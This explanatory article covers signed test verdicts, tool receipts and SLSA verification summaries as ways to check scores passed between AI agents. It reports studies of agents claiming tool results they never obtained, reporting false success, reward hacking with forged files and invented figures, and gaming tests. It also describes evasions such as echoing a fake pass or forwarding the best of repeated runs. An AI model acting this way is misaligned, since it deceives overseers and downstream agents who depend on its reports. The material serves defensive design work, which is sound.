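# Checking signed verdicts in handoffs between AI agents

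## What passes between agents at a handoff, and how a signature is checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as editing files, running commands or querying a database. Companies now often split one job among several agents. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a brief for each subagent, and a merger combines what the subagents return into a final action, such as a payment schedule.

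A handoff is a point at which one agent passes work to another. The work itself, called the artefact, may be a patch, a file, a dataset or a report. The sending agent usually passes statements about the artefact too, and many of those are scores, such as "all tests passed". The receiving agent rarely sees how a score was produced, but a signed verdict gives it more reason to trust the score. The evaluator, meaning the program, model or person that judged the artefact, signs the result with a key that the sending agent does not hold. Code on the receiving side, called the checker, tests that signature before the agent acts.

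The common protocols do not do this on their own. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, sets out how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that it standardises tasks, messages, the artefacts that tasks produce, and the cards that describe agents. The client sees the remote agent's card, a task number and a series of states, but not the agent's tools, memory or plans. The remote agent's own code sets the "completed" state. A2A lets an agent's owner sign the card, but Chen and colleagues note that it defines no integrity fields for messages or artefacts, so a score is sent as ordinary content that the sender wrote.

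### The billing library

Suppose agent A's job is to repair a company's billing library. The evaluator, a test service, runs its suite of 50 tests on the repaired library, and 31 pass. A hands the library to agent B with the message "50 of 50 tests pass". B builds an invoicing service on top of it and repeats the figure when handing the service to agent C, which prepares the release. C may now mistake B's statement for a second confirmation, although B only repeated A's claim and 19 tests failed.

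Such a message can arise without A intending to deceive anyone. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, lists three ordinary causes: an attacker's text steered the agent (prompt injection), the model reported a failed tool call as a success, or another process sent the message in A's name. All three look the same to B.

### Digests, signatures, keys and nonces

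A digest is a short fingerprint of some bytes, computed by a hash function. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, and changing one character in the file changes the digest. Identifying a file by its digest relies on nobody being able to construct two different files with the same digest.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. In NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signatory computes the signature with a private key, usually over a digest of the data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, so the scheme depends on keeping that key secret. A valid signature shows, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* overview, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards, but it doesn't show that the information was true.

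A public key does not show whose key it is. If B accepted whatever key came with the message, A could generate a new key pair, label it "test service" and sign anything. B's operator therefore stores the evaluator's public key beforehand, as a pinned key. RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, an architecture for judging remote computers from signed evidence, uses the term "trust anchor" for a stored key together with data that limits the kinds of information for which B accepts it. With signed A2A cards, by contrast, the client can fetch the key from an address named in the signature's header. Ghumare (2026), in the second part of *A2A v1.0*, warns that this protects the card's integrity but does not settle identity, so the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. B's operator makes that decision in advance by pinning the key.

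Signatures cover bytes, and JSON, the text format in which most agents exchange structured data, allows many byte sequences for the same content. For example, `{"total": 50, "passed": 31}` and `{"passed":31,"total":50}` have different digests, so a valid signature on one fails on the other. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a fixed form, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which removes whitespace between elements, sorts the field names, writes each number in one way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both sides apply JCS before they sign or check, so the record can be sent in any layout. JCS also forbids duplicate field names, since one program might read the first value and another the last in a record with both `"passed": 31` and `"passed": 50`. The older alternative, JSON Web Signature, converts the data into a fixed text encoding and signs that text.

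A signature stays valid when somebody sends the same record again, which is called a replay. To guard against this, the signed record includes a nonce, a fresh random number meant to be used once. B can remember the nonces it has accepted and refuse repeats, or it can choose the nonce itself and require the verdict to include it. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, leaves open who generates the nonce. In one arrangement, the receiving party creates the nonce and sends it to the appraising party. In another, the appraisal result exposes the nonce and the receiving party checks that it matches.

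### Three versions of the same handoff

In the plain-text version, B receives the sentence "50 of 50 tests pass" and the library. A persuasive account of how A fixed the bugs would not verify the test result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about safe delegation, stating that an agent's fluent explanation does not verify any link in the chain from request to outcome. An encrypted and authenticated connection does not help either, because it establishes only who sent the sentence, and the sender is the party B doubts.

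In the next version, A signs the sentence with its own key. A relay between A and B can then no longer change the figure unnoticed, and A's operator can hardly deny later that A sent it. Chen and colleagues measured this kind of protection on simulated business tasks in which an orchestrator passed a list of the user's requirements to other agents. When a relay rewrote a requirement, runs with unsigned lists broke the user's requirements 79.2 percentage points more often than runs with signed lists, which never did. The researchers then planted one adversarial line where the orchestrator would read it before the list was signed. Unsafe decisions with signed lists rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with the model Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every such case, the list was already wrong when the experiment's own software, which held the key, signed it. A's message contains a test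 count instead of requirements, but it is also signed after the error is made. A's signature therefore proves only that A said "50 of 50", whether A was mistaken or, as Ghosh points out, lying.

In the remaining version, the evaluator signs the result, 31 of 50, and A only carries it to B. RFC Editor calls this pattern the passport model. A is like a citizen who gives evidence to the passport office (the evaluator), receives a passport (the signed verdict) and shows it to a border officer (B). The officer checks the passport against the border's own rules without repeating the passport office's work. A can lose the verdict but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

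All of this depends on where the signing key is stored. If A starts the test runner in its own workspace and can read the file that holds the key, the evaluator's signature gives B no more assurance than A's own would. *Notarized Agents* (2026), in a review of formats for signed records of agent actions, describes a design with three possible places for the key: inside the agent's process, which gives the weakest assurance, in a mediator that the agent's operator runs, or with an independent third party. A mediator protects B if agent A misbehaves, but it does much less if A's operator has a reason to inflate the score, which is a real possibility in handoffs between companies.

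### A small verdict and the order of B's checks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* offers a starting point for the contents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a party that has confirmed a piece of work signs a credential that names the certifier, the agent, the task, the date and the specification. That wording has no slot for the digest of the work, and without one A could attach the credential to a later version. The supply-chain framework in-toto, which maintains common formats for signed statements about software, has a format for test results as well. in-toto's version records an overall result, the configuration, and the names of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. Names are more useful to B than a count, because B may depend on only a few of the functions under test. A cut-down verdict for the billing library, with the long values shortened, could look like this:

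```json
{
  "type": "test-verdict",
  "issuer": "tests.example.org",
  "key_id": "evaluator-key-3",
  "artefact": "sha256:9f3c...e1",
  "task": "billing-repair-117",
  "suite": "billing-tests@sha256:41b7...0d",
  "passed": 31,
  "total": 50,
  "issued": "2026-12-01T10:04:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-02T10:04:00Z",
  "nonce": "b1946ac9...",
  "sig": "..."
}
```

B's checker should be ordinary code, not another language model. On the same runs, Chen and colleagues found that a fixed program caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, while a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. Comparing digests and dates is even more mechanical than checking those decisions. The checker first parses the record strictly, rejecting malformed JSON, duplicate names and unknown fields. It then runs six checks in order and stops at the first failure.

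1. Issuer key. The checker looks up `issuer` and `key_id` in B's own registry of pinned keys. If there is no entry, or if B's operator has revoked the key, the verdict fails, whatever key the message itself supplies. The entry also has to say what the key is good for. B may hold A's public key for ordinary messages, and that key must not count for test results.

2. Signature. The checker removes `sig`, puts the remaining fields into canonical form and verifies the signature with the pinned key. If A changed 31 to 50 after the evaluator signed, the check fails here. The `type` field is inside the signed bytes for a reason. Ghosh adds a similar label to everything a key signs, so that nobody can pass off a signature on one kind of record as a signature on another.

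3. Artefact digest. The checker computes the digest of the library that B actually holds and compares it with `artefact`. Taking the digest from A's message would defeat the purpose. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, likewise recompute the hash over the exact bytes that the receiver supplies. A genuine 50 of 50 for some other library fails at this point. Since a library consists of many files, the evaluator and B also need one agreed way of packing them into a single sequence of bytes, or honest verdicts will fail too.

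4. Task and test suite. The checker compares `task` with the job that B is taking over and `suite` with the suites that B's operator accepts. Something can look like a test run and test nothing: Ghosh gives the example of `go test -run NONE`, which selects no tests and still reports success. The digest inside the `suite` field guards against quieter changes. If somebody deleted the nineteen failing tests, the library would score a perfect 31 of 31 under the same suite name.

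5. Date and nonce. The verdict must be within its dates and its nonce must be new to B. Ghosh's receiver refuses, by default, any message dated more than 300 seconds from its own clock, and remembers up to 4,096 nonces per sender. When it discards a nonce to make room, it refuses anything from that sender dated no later than the discarded message. After a restart it refuses everything signed before the restart, since it can no longer tell what it had accepted. Five minutes suits messages better than verdicts, because a test result may be hours old at the handoff, so B needs a longer window and a longer memory. Each receiver keeps its own record, which means that C can accept the same verdict after B has used it.

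6. Result. Only now does the checker compare 31 of 50 with B's threshold, and it reads the numbers from the signed record and ignores A's sentence. If B's operator requires all 50, the library fails, although every cryptographic check succeeded. The threshold belongs to B. An agent building a throwaway demonstration might reasonably accept 31.

This order follows published designs fairly closely. Liu and Yu also check the registry and key identifier first, then the signature and dates, then the hash and the nonce. Ghosh puts structure and signature before everything else so that the receiver spends no effort on the claims in a forged message. The later checks allow some freedom in their order, but B should not mark a nonce as used while the verdict might still pass on a second try, for instance when the first try failed because B had not yet loaded the right suite definition.

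If the evaluator issues only one verdict per nonce, letting B choose the nonce also prevents A from picking the best of several verdicts. Some test suites give different results from run to run. Without the one-verdict limit, A could run such a suite twenty times and forward the best result, and all six checks would succeed.

### When the verdict is missing

An agent can hide a result of 31 out of 50 by leaving out the verdict, so B's rule for missing verdicts matters as much as its rule for bad ones.

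Ghosh gives each claim one of three results: proven, unproven or failed. A well-formed claim without evidence is unproven, and the receiver should treat it as the sender's word. The request type can also list claims that need proof, and a receiver in strict mode rejects the message if any of them lacks it. B can similarly decide whether it needs a verdict based on what it is about to do. It can read the library to plan the work without one, but when it builds the invoicing service on the library, it must treat a missing verdict as a failing one, since otherwise A would gain by leaving the verdict out.

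B can still try to get a verdict by asking A for one, running the tests itself, or sending the library straight to the evaluator. The last option resembles what RFC Editor calls the background-check model, named after the employer who contacts an applicant's previous employer directly. A no longer delivers the verdict, but B has to wait for it, and the evaluator must be reachable at that moment. If B goes ahead without any verdict, it should at least tell C that "50 of 50" is A's unverified report, because C may otherwise take the figure as fact.

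Stopping when a check fails can reduce the amount of useful work a system completes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the system made one attempt to repair a decision that failed its check, then stopped. With Qwen3-8B, the signed lists did not detectably reduce useful work compared with structured, unsigned handoffs, but with gpt-oss-20b they reduced the share of runs that ended in a correct decision by 28.7 percentage points. Honest components can also cause a stop. For example, a relay that shortens a signed record to save space breaks the signature by changing the record's content.

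### Four ways a score can be false

A may have invented or altered the score, as with "50 of 50" in the billing example. The issuer and signature checks detect this because A cannot produce the evaluator's signature on a score the evaluator never gave.

The score may be genuine but belong to another artefact, or to an older version of this one. B can detect this by recomputing the artefact's digest and comparing it with the one in the signed record, but not if the signature covers only the words "50 of 50 tests pass". Even when the digests match, the verdict may be out of date because something around the library has changed, such as a database it reads.

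A may have fooled the evaluator. Suppose that A rewrites the library to recognise the 50 test inputs and return the expected answers, but leaves the billing errors in place. The evaluator runs the suite, sees 50 passes and signs that result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that an agent can optimise a stand-in for the real goal, alter the thing under evaluation, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. A verdict obtained in this way passes all of B's checks. The signature makes the score seem more trustworthy than it is, and B is likely to pass that misplaced confidence on to C.

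The test may also have measured the wrong thing, even if no one cheated. The 50 tests might cover invoices in a single currency, while B's service has to issue refunds in several. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that no single machine check will generally be enough for goals such as making a document accurate, and recommends layers of checks, with human judgment for what remains ambiguous.

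A signature directly protects only against scores that were invented, altered or belong to another artefact. Liu and Yu say explicitly that, in their own design, if a trusted system signs output that an attacker directed, the record faithfully attests to that output. If the evaluator was fooled, B needs a better evaluator. The signed record offers some indirect help against a badly chosen test, because the `suite` field identifies exactly which tests the evaluator ran. B's operator can read those tests before adding the suite to the accepted list, and may notice that none of them issues a refund.

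## Receipts from tools and services for results an agent reports

In the billing example, the test service ran its suite and A misreported the outcome. An agent can also report a result when no tool ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, looked for such cases in logs from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. Much of the problem came from the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never executed the call. In a sample of 100 runs, a majority of three human annotators accepted eight plausible answers from agents that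 had run no tool.

Such cases look rarer among current coding products, although the samples are small. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of model and coding software 18 times each and compared the agents' final messages with their command logs. Parikh counted three faults together: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while reporting almost nothing. Gemini CLI showed one of these faults in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations showed none.

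Agents also fake the intermediate steps of long jobs. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, and recorded every command and file access to look for reward hacks, in which a model earns a good score by manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the task. The rate of hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, these rates rose to 1.8%, 1.2% and 22.3% respectively. The largest group, 31% of the hacks, included forged completion markers, invented intermediate files and skipped checks. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model, but it read the script that checked submissions, inferred that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with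 made-up performance figures.

Thaman also tried several defences, including step verification, in which the grader checked that intermediate files came from running a specified command or contained a token the agent could not forge. Step verification alone cut the average rate of reward hacking from 6.5% to 4.4%. Together with three other measures, such as moving the grader out of the agent's reach, it cut the rate to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

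Agents often report success on tasks they failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could check the outcome independently. Advani thinks this may have discouraged false claims, but would need more such environments to establish the cause. Having another language model judge the run helped little. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of completion.

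Receipts can expose only some of the false claims in agents' reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. Only 13.3% of these misdescribed a measurement, an action or the outcome of a check, the kind of error that a record of the tool call can reveal. Another 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes even though the edits were real and the tests passed. The shares may differ among errors that no user noticed.

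### NabaOS: comparing claims with receipts

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) proposes NabaOS, a system that checks an agent's reply against signed records of its tool calls. The design depends on a separation within the agent, in which the language model only requests a call and another program, the runtime, executes it.

Suppose a user asks for emails from Alice. The runtime runs the search and writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, digests of the input and the raw output, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as senders and subjects. Code written for each tool decides which facts to extract. The runtime then adds a keyed code:

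`HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, SECRET_KEY)`

The model receives the search results and the receipt's identifier, but never the key. It tags each factual claim in its reply with the claim's type and the receipt that supports it. A verification engine looks up the receipt, checks the code and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. If the receipt records three emails and the reply mentions five, the claim fails. A claim that nothing was found requires a receipt with zero results, and a claim from a website requires a receipt showing that the agent fetched a page from that site. The user then sees the reply with a trust level attached to its claims.

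The formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, although Basu states that changing the count would invalidate the code. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count from 31 to 50 without invalidating the code. A checker with the raw output could still detect the change by checking the output against its digest and recounting the results. This hardly matters inside one runtime, where the model cannot edit receipts, but if receipts are passed to another agent, the code should cover every field.

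Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages, 600 clean and 1,200 with an inserted error. The results measure how well the system detects errors, not how often agents make them.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found, despite results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
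| Source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the rates in the table, which is about 87%. NabaOS raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. Asking the model twice and flagging differences caught 45% of the errors, with 12% false alarms and a delay of three to five seconds.

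Receipts cannot settle every claim. If the agent writes that Alice seems worried, NabaOS can confirm that emails from Alice exist, but not that the inference is sound. It may miss a subtly misleading paraphrase, and it cannot check whether the tool's data were right. The tags are also voluntary. Between 85% and 92% of replies included them, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats a reply without tags as having no evidence. A model that consistently produced false tags could pass inferences off as tool output, though checking the receipts would still expose invented calls and wrong counts.

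When NabaOS's runtime does not control an autonomous agent's tool calls, NabaOS has no receipts for the agent's internal steps. It instead fetches cited web pages again and repeats calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. An agent that inherits work from another company is usually in the same position. For B, repeating the calculation would mean running the 50 tests itself.

### Who can check a shared-key code

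HMAC, the method behind the NabaOS receipts, mixes a secret key *K* into the digest of a message *m*:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ipad and opad are fixed constants. A program checks a code by recomputing it from the same key and message and comparing the results, so anyone who can check a receipt has the key needed to forge one.

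This is not a drawback when one company runs both A and B and mainly distrusts what its language models write. The runtime makes the receipts, the company's checker verifies them, and the models never see the key. *Notarized Agents* points out that because the runtime belongs to the agent's side, its receipts offer no defence against a compromised operator.

If B belongs to another company, it has three poor options. Without the key, B cannot tell a genuine code from random characters. If A's operator shares the key, B can check the receipts, but A's operator could have forged any of them, and B could now forge them too, so they prove nothing to C. B could also ask A's operator to check the receipts, but it would then depend on the party whose claim it wants to verify.

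HMAC can work across companies if the test service shares a separate key with B and keeps it from A. B then knows that any valid code it didn't make itself came from the service. C still can't check the code, and the service needs a different key for every customer. A public-key signature avoids both problems.

### A wrapper that signs for the agent

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places a wrapper called the action attestation layer between an agent and its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper computes a digest of the arguments, forwards the call and computes a digest of the result. It sends both digests, with the tool's name, an identifier and the time, to a trusted component called the Verifier Stack, which signs them with an RSA private key. The signed receipt goes into a log, where small auditing programs and models compare the agent's actions with a written specification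 of what it may do. The Verifier Stack rejects calls that bypass the wrapper.

Anyone with the RSA public key can check these receipts, including an agent at another company. But the Verifier Stack runs as a local service beside the agent, so whoever controls the machine also controls the key. A mediator run by A's operator has the same weakness.

Gupta tested the whole system in 150 episodes, measuring how quickly it detected an agent breaking its rules. Detection took 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Removing the attestation layer made detection 13.4 seconds slower. The false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in the results table. The experiment did not test false scores at a handoff, so the results provide little evidence of how well the receipts would protect B.

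### The called service as signer

*Notarized Agents* has the service that the agent calls sign the receipt. Its protocol, Sello, is meant for owners whose agents run on infrastructure that someone else operates. The agent presents an authorisation token containing the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from swapping in a different key. The service checks the token, performs the request and writes a receipt with digests of the input and output, a status and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs the encrypted record with its own private key.

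The service submits the receipt to a public log that only allows additions. Independent witnesses co-sign the log's state, so its operator cannot rewrite old entries undetected. To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner computes the token's digest, searches the log for it, checks each entry and signature, and decrypts the contents. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a hosted log. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes.

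The log also helps when somebody steals a service's key. A thief can write any date into a forged receipt but cannot backdate its entry in the log. Sello therefore rejects receipts logged after the service revoked the key. Forgeries logged before the revocation still pass.

Sello cannot detect an agent that avoids the service, because the service issues a receipt only when it is called. The log might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would verify. A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false record. The biggest practical obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts. *Notarized Agents* puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says services have little reason to start without regulation, a link to payments or customers willing to pay for receipts.

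### Applying the designs to "50 of 50"

| Design | Who holds the key | Who must cooperate | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | A's runtime | A's operator | Holders of the secret key, who can also forge receipts |
| Action attestation layer | The Verifier Stack beside A | A's operator | Anyone with the public key |
| Sello | The test service | The test service, the token issuer and the log | Anyone can check the signature; only A's owner can read the contents |

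Suppose A and B work for the same company, which uses NabaOS. B's checker looks up the receipt for the test run. If the code that reads test output extracts the number of passes, the receipt contains 31, and the check fails because A claimed 50. If A never ran the tests, it has no receipt to cite.

With the action attestation layer, B also needs the test output, because the receipt contains only its digest. The genuine output shows 31 passes and matches the digest, so B can detect an edited version. If A belongs to another company that wants to hide the failures, this check doesn't protect B, because that company can have its Verifier Stack sign a digest of any output it likes.

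A's operator cannot do this under Sello because it lacks the test service's key. B could still misread the receipt. The standard status field allows "success", "error" or "denied", and a test run that finishes with 19 failures would presumably count as a successful call. The service would need to put the numbers 31 and 50 in the receipt's optional fields. B would also need to be able to read them, but Sello encrypts the contents for A's owner. *Notarized Agents* suggests, as a future extension, encrypting a receipt for a regulator as well as the owner. A test service could encrypt the receipt for B in the same way, or it could give A an ordinary signed verdict to pass on.

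### False claims behind genuine receipts

A can easily get around receipts that its own side issues if it has a general-purpose tool, such as a shell. It can run `echo "50 of 50 tests pass"`, which prints that sentence. NabaOS and the action attestation layer would both issue a valid receipt, because the call took place and returned those words. B's checker therefore has to establish which command ran and accept test results only from the test tool. A separate test service avoids the problem because A does not write the service's output. Ghosh's PCM similarly ties claims to records that the sender cannot write.

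A receipt can also refer to an earlier version of the work. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what they had done. In four cases, an agent reported that newly built code worked or had passed verification, although that code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. Receipts for the earlier runs would have been genuine. A digest of the tool's input may not expose the change, because the input may be just a folder name, which stays the same when the files inside it change. Like a signed verdict, the receipt needs to include the digest of the library itself.

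Sometimes the tool returns bad data and the agent reports it faithfully. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke tools during 2,100 runs by four agents. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of all runs, and in 38.3% of runs where the tool returned only part of the data. One agent read half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A receipt would match the data the agent saw, so B would have to know how many rows the table should contain to catch the error.

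Even a complete and correctly reported test run may not support the agent's conclusion. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined requests that ten coding models had failed to fulfil at the first attempt, and 59% of those failures followed a clean local test run. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a stand-in for the real application. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it in the real application. A signed receipt for that test would have been valid, and B would have had to notice that the test never involved the real application.

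## Verdicts signed by a separate party: SLSA verification summaries

A receipt records what a tool did, but B still has to judge whether that supports A's claim. In software supply-chain security, a receiver can delegate this judgement to a party it trusts. That party examines the artefact and the evidence about it against a written policy, then signs the outcome. Later receivers can rely on that outcome without repeating the examination.

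SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between its source code and its users. It defines a record for the outcome of a verification, called the Verification Summary Attestation (VSA). The current version, 1.2, extends the specification to writing and reviewing source code and is compatible with version 1.1 (SLSA, 2025).

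A typical VSA records how securely a platform built a piece of software. At Build Level 1 a record of the build exists, and at Level 3 whoever wrote the build steps cannot forge that record. The levels do not measure whether the software works, and SLSA does not address producers who deliberately publish malicious software. The billing library could reach Level 3 and still fail 19 of its 50 tests, so B must not treat a Level 3 VSA as a test result. Users of the format may define their own result values, so a test service can also report test outcomes in a VSA.

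### The billing verdict in SLSA's form

Suppose the test service's policy requires all 50 tests to pass. The service runs the suite and first writes a detailed record, for instance in in-toto's test-result format, listing the 31 passed and 19 failed tests by name. It then compares that record with the policy and signs a summary. With long values and web addresses shortened, the summary looks like this:

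```json
{
  "_type": "Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "billing-2.4.1.tar.gz",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9f3c...e1"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "verification_summary/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": {"id": "tests.example.org"},
    "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T10:04:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "packages/billing-2.4.1.tar.gz",
    "policy": {
      "uri": "policies/billing-all-50",
      "digest": {"sha256": "c27a...90"}
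    },
    "inputAttestations": [{
      "uri": "results/billing-repair-117",
      "digest": {"sha256": "5d08...4b"}
    }],
    "verificationResult": "FAILED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["FAILED"]
  }
}
```

The signature is in an envelope around this statement. The fields have the following meanings:

| Field | Content | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and digest of the artefact | Yes |
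| `predicateType` | Type of record, here a verification summary | Yes |
| `verifier` | Identity of the issuer, optionally with the versions of its tools | Yes |
| `timeVerified` | Time at which the issuer checked the artefact | No |
| `resourceUri` | Address from which the receiver should fetch the artefact | Yes |
| `policy` | Address of the policy and preferably its digest | Yes |
| `inputAttestations` | Digests of the evidence that the issuer examined | No |
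| `verificationResult` | `PASSED` or `FAILED` | Yes |
| `verifiedLevels` | Levels or other properties that the artefact reached, or `FAILED` | Yes |
| `dependencyLevels` | Number of dependencies at each level | No |
| `slsaVersion` | Version of SLSA that the issuer used | No |

The summary has no standard field for the numbers 31 and 50. B can fetch the detailed record through `inputAttestations`, check its digest and count the names, but only if the service filled in that field and lets B see the record. Otherwise B cannot apply its own threshold. An agent that would accept 31 passes for a throwaway demonstration has to ask for a second summary under a more lenient policy.

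When B hands its invoicing service to C, the library becomes a dependency of that service. An issuer that examines the service can match the library's digest to the library's VSA and count the library in `dependencyLevels`. This field only gives the number of dependencies at each level and does not name them, so C needs the library's own VSA to learn the test outcome. C's checker also has to distinguish an empty field, which means the service has no dependencies, from a missing one, which means the issuer makes no claim about them.

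### The seven required checks

SLSA requires a receiver to take seven steps before relying on a VSA:

1. Verify the signature with a pinned key.
2. Compare the digest in `subject` with the digest of the artefact.
3. Confirm that `predicateType` names a verification summary.
4. Confirm that the issuer in `verifier` matches the key that made the signature. GitHub's key, for example, may sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google's deployment service.
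5. Compare `resourceUri` with the expected address, which shows that B is using the summary for its intended purpose.
6. Confirm that `verificationResult` is `PASSED`.
7. Confirm that `verifiedLevels` contains the expected value.

The billing summary succeeds at the first five steps and fails at the sixth.

These steps leave out some protections that B needs. SLSA does not require the receiver to check the policy or the date, though it may, and the format has no standard field for an expiry date or a nonce. Suppose the test service also offers a policy for early drafts that requires only 30 passes. The library passes under that policy, and A forwards the result. If both policies produce the same value in `verifiedLevels`, all seven steps succeed. B should therefore compare the policy's digest with the one its operator approved. The service could also use a separate value for each policy,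 such as `BILLING_ALL_50`, so that the seventh step fails if A forwards a result from the wrong policy.

The missing nonce matters less because the digest ties the summary to one exact file. If A resends the summary, B learns nothing false about that file. The date still matters when something outside the file can change the verdict.

Real summaries may lack values that these checks need. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* shows that Macaron, a tool for checking software against policies, leaves `verifiedLevels` empty in its VSAs but includes the full text of the policy. A receiver therefore has no levels to compare in the seventh step and must read the policy instead. In one example, a software repository passed a policy of three checks, two of them on its provenance.

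Even a complete set of checks does not protect against a compromised issuer, such as a test service with a malicious employee. SLSA says so and advises receivers to choose carefully whose keys they accept.

### Keeping the key away from the work under test

Testing A's library means running A's code, which could sign a false pass if it runs where the test service keeps its signing key. SLSA addresses the same risk on build platforms, where users write the build steps and administrators run a separate part called the control plane. The control plane must produce the provenance, because a build step that wrote its own record could describe a build that never happened.

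This rule is stricter at higher levels. At Level 1, the provenance does not need a signature. Level 2 requires some protection against tampering by users but sets no minimum strength. It aims to deter people who would face legal or financial risk if they evaded the controls. At Level 3, the environment that runs the user's steps must not have access to the signing key, and the control plane must generate or verify almost every field in the provenance. A build must also be unable to alter another build's memory, leave changes behind for the next build, or put false entries in a shared cache.

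A test service can follow the Level 3 rule, except that it should compute the digest of the library under test itself, before it runs any of A's code. SLSA lets the user's build steps supply the names and digests of the files they produce. In a test verdict, the digest identifies the library that was tested, so if A could supply it, A could submit a good library and put the digest of a bad one on the pass.

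Isolation has limits, too. SLSA describes Level 3 as ensuring only that a well-intentioned build runs securely. A library that cannot reach the key might still interfere with the test program running beside it and make failures look like passes. The control plane would then sign the wrong result. An intruder could also take over the build platform itself, as in the SolarWinds attack, where the attacker injected malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA's higher levels make such an attack harder but do not rule it out.

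The arrangement does reduce the work for B's operator. Someone has to review the test service's security by hand, but a program can then check every verdict the service signs. Without the service, the operator would have to assess each sending agent separately.

### Verdicts that A carries and verdicts that B requests

SLSA defines the record but doesn't specify who must deliver it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes two delivery models, the passport and the background check. Its three main roles are an Attester, which supplies evidence about itself; a Verifier, which appraises the evidence against a policy; and a Relying Party, which decides what to do with the result under its own policy. The roles were designed mainly for devices, but they fit the billing example, with A as the Attester, the library as the evidence,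 the test service as the Verifier and B as the Relying Party.

In the passport model, A carries the verdict. A can show it to several receivers, and the test service can be offline when B checks it, but A can also withhold a `FAILED` summary. In the background-check model, B requests the verdict, so A cannot withhold it, but B has to wait and needs permission to share the library with the service.

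The choice also affects which formats need to be standard. In the passport model, A and the test service can exchange evidence in any format, but B has to understand verdicts from every issuer it trusts. Birkholz and colleagues therefore consider standard formats more important for verdicts than for evidence. A VSA is a standard format for verdicts.

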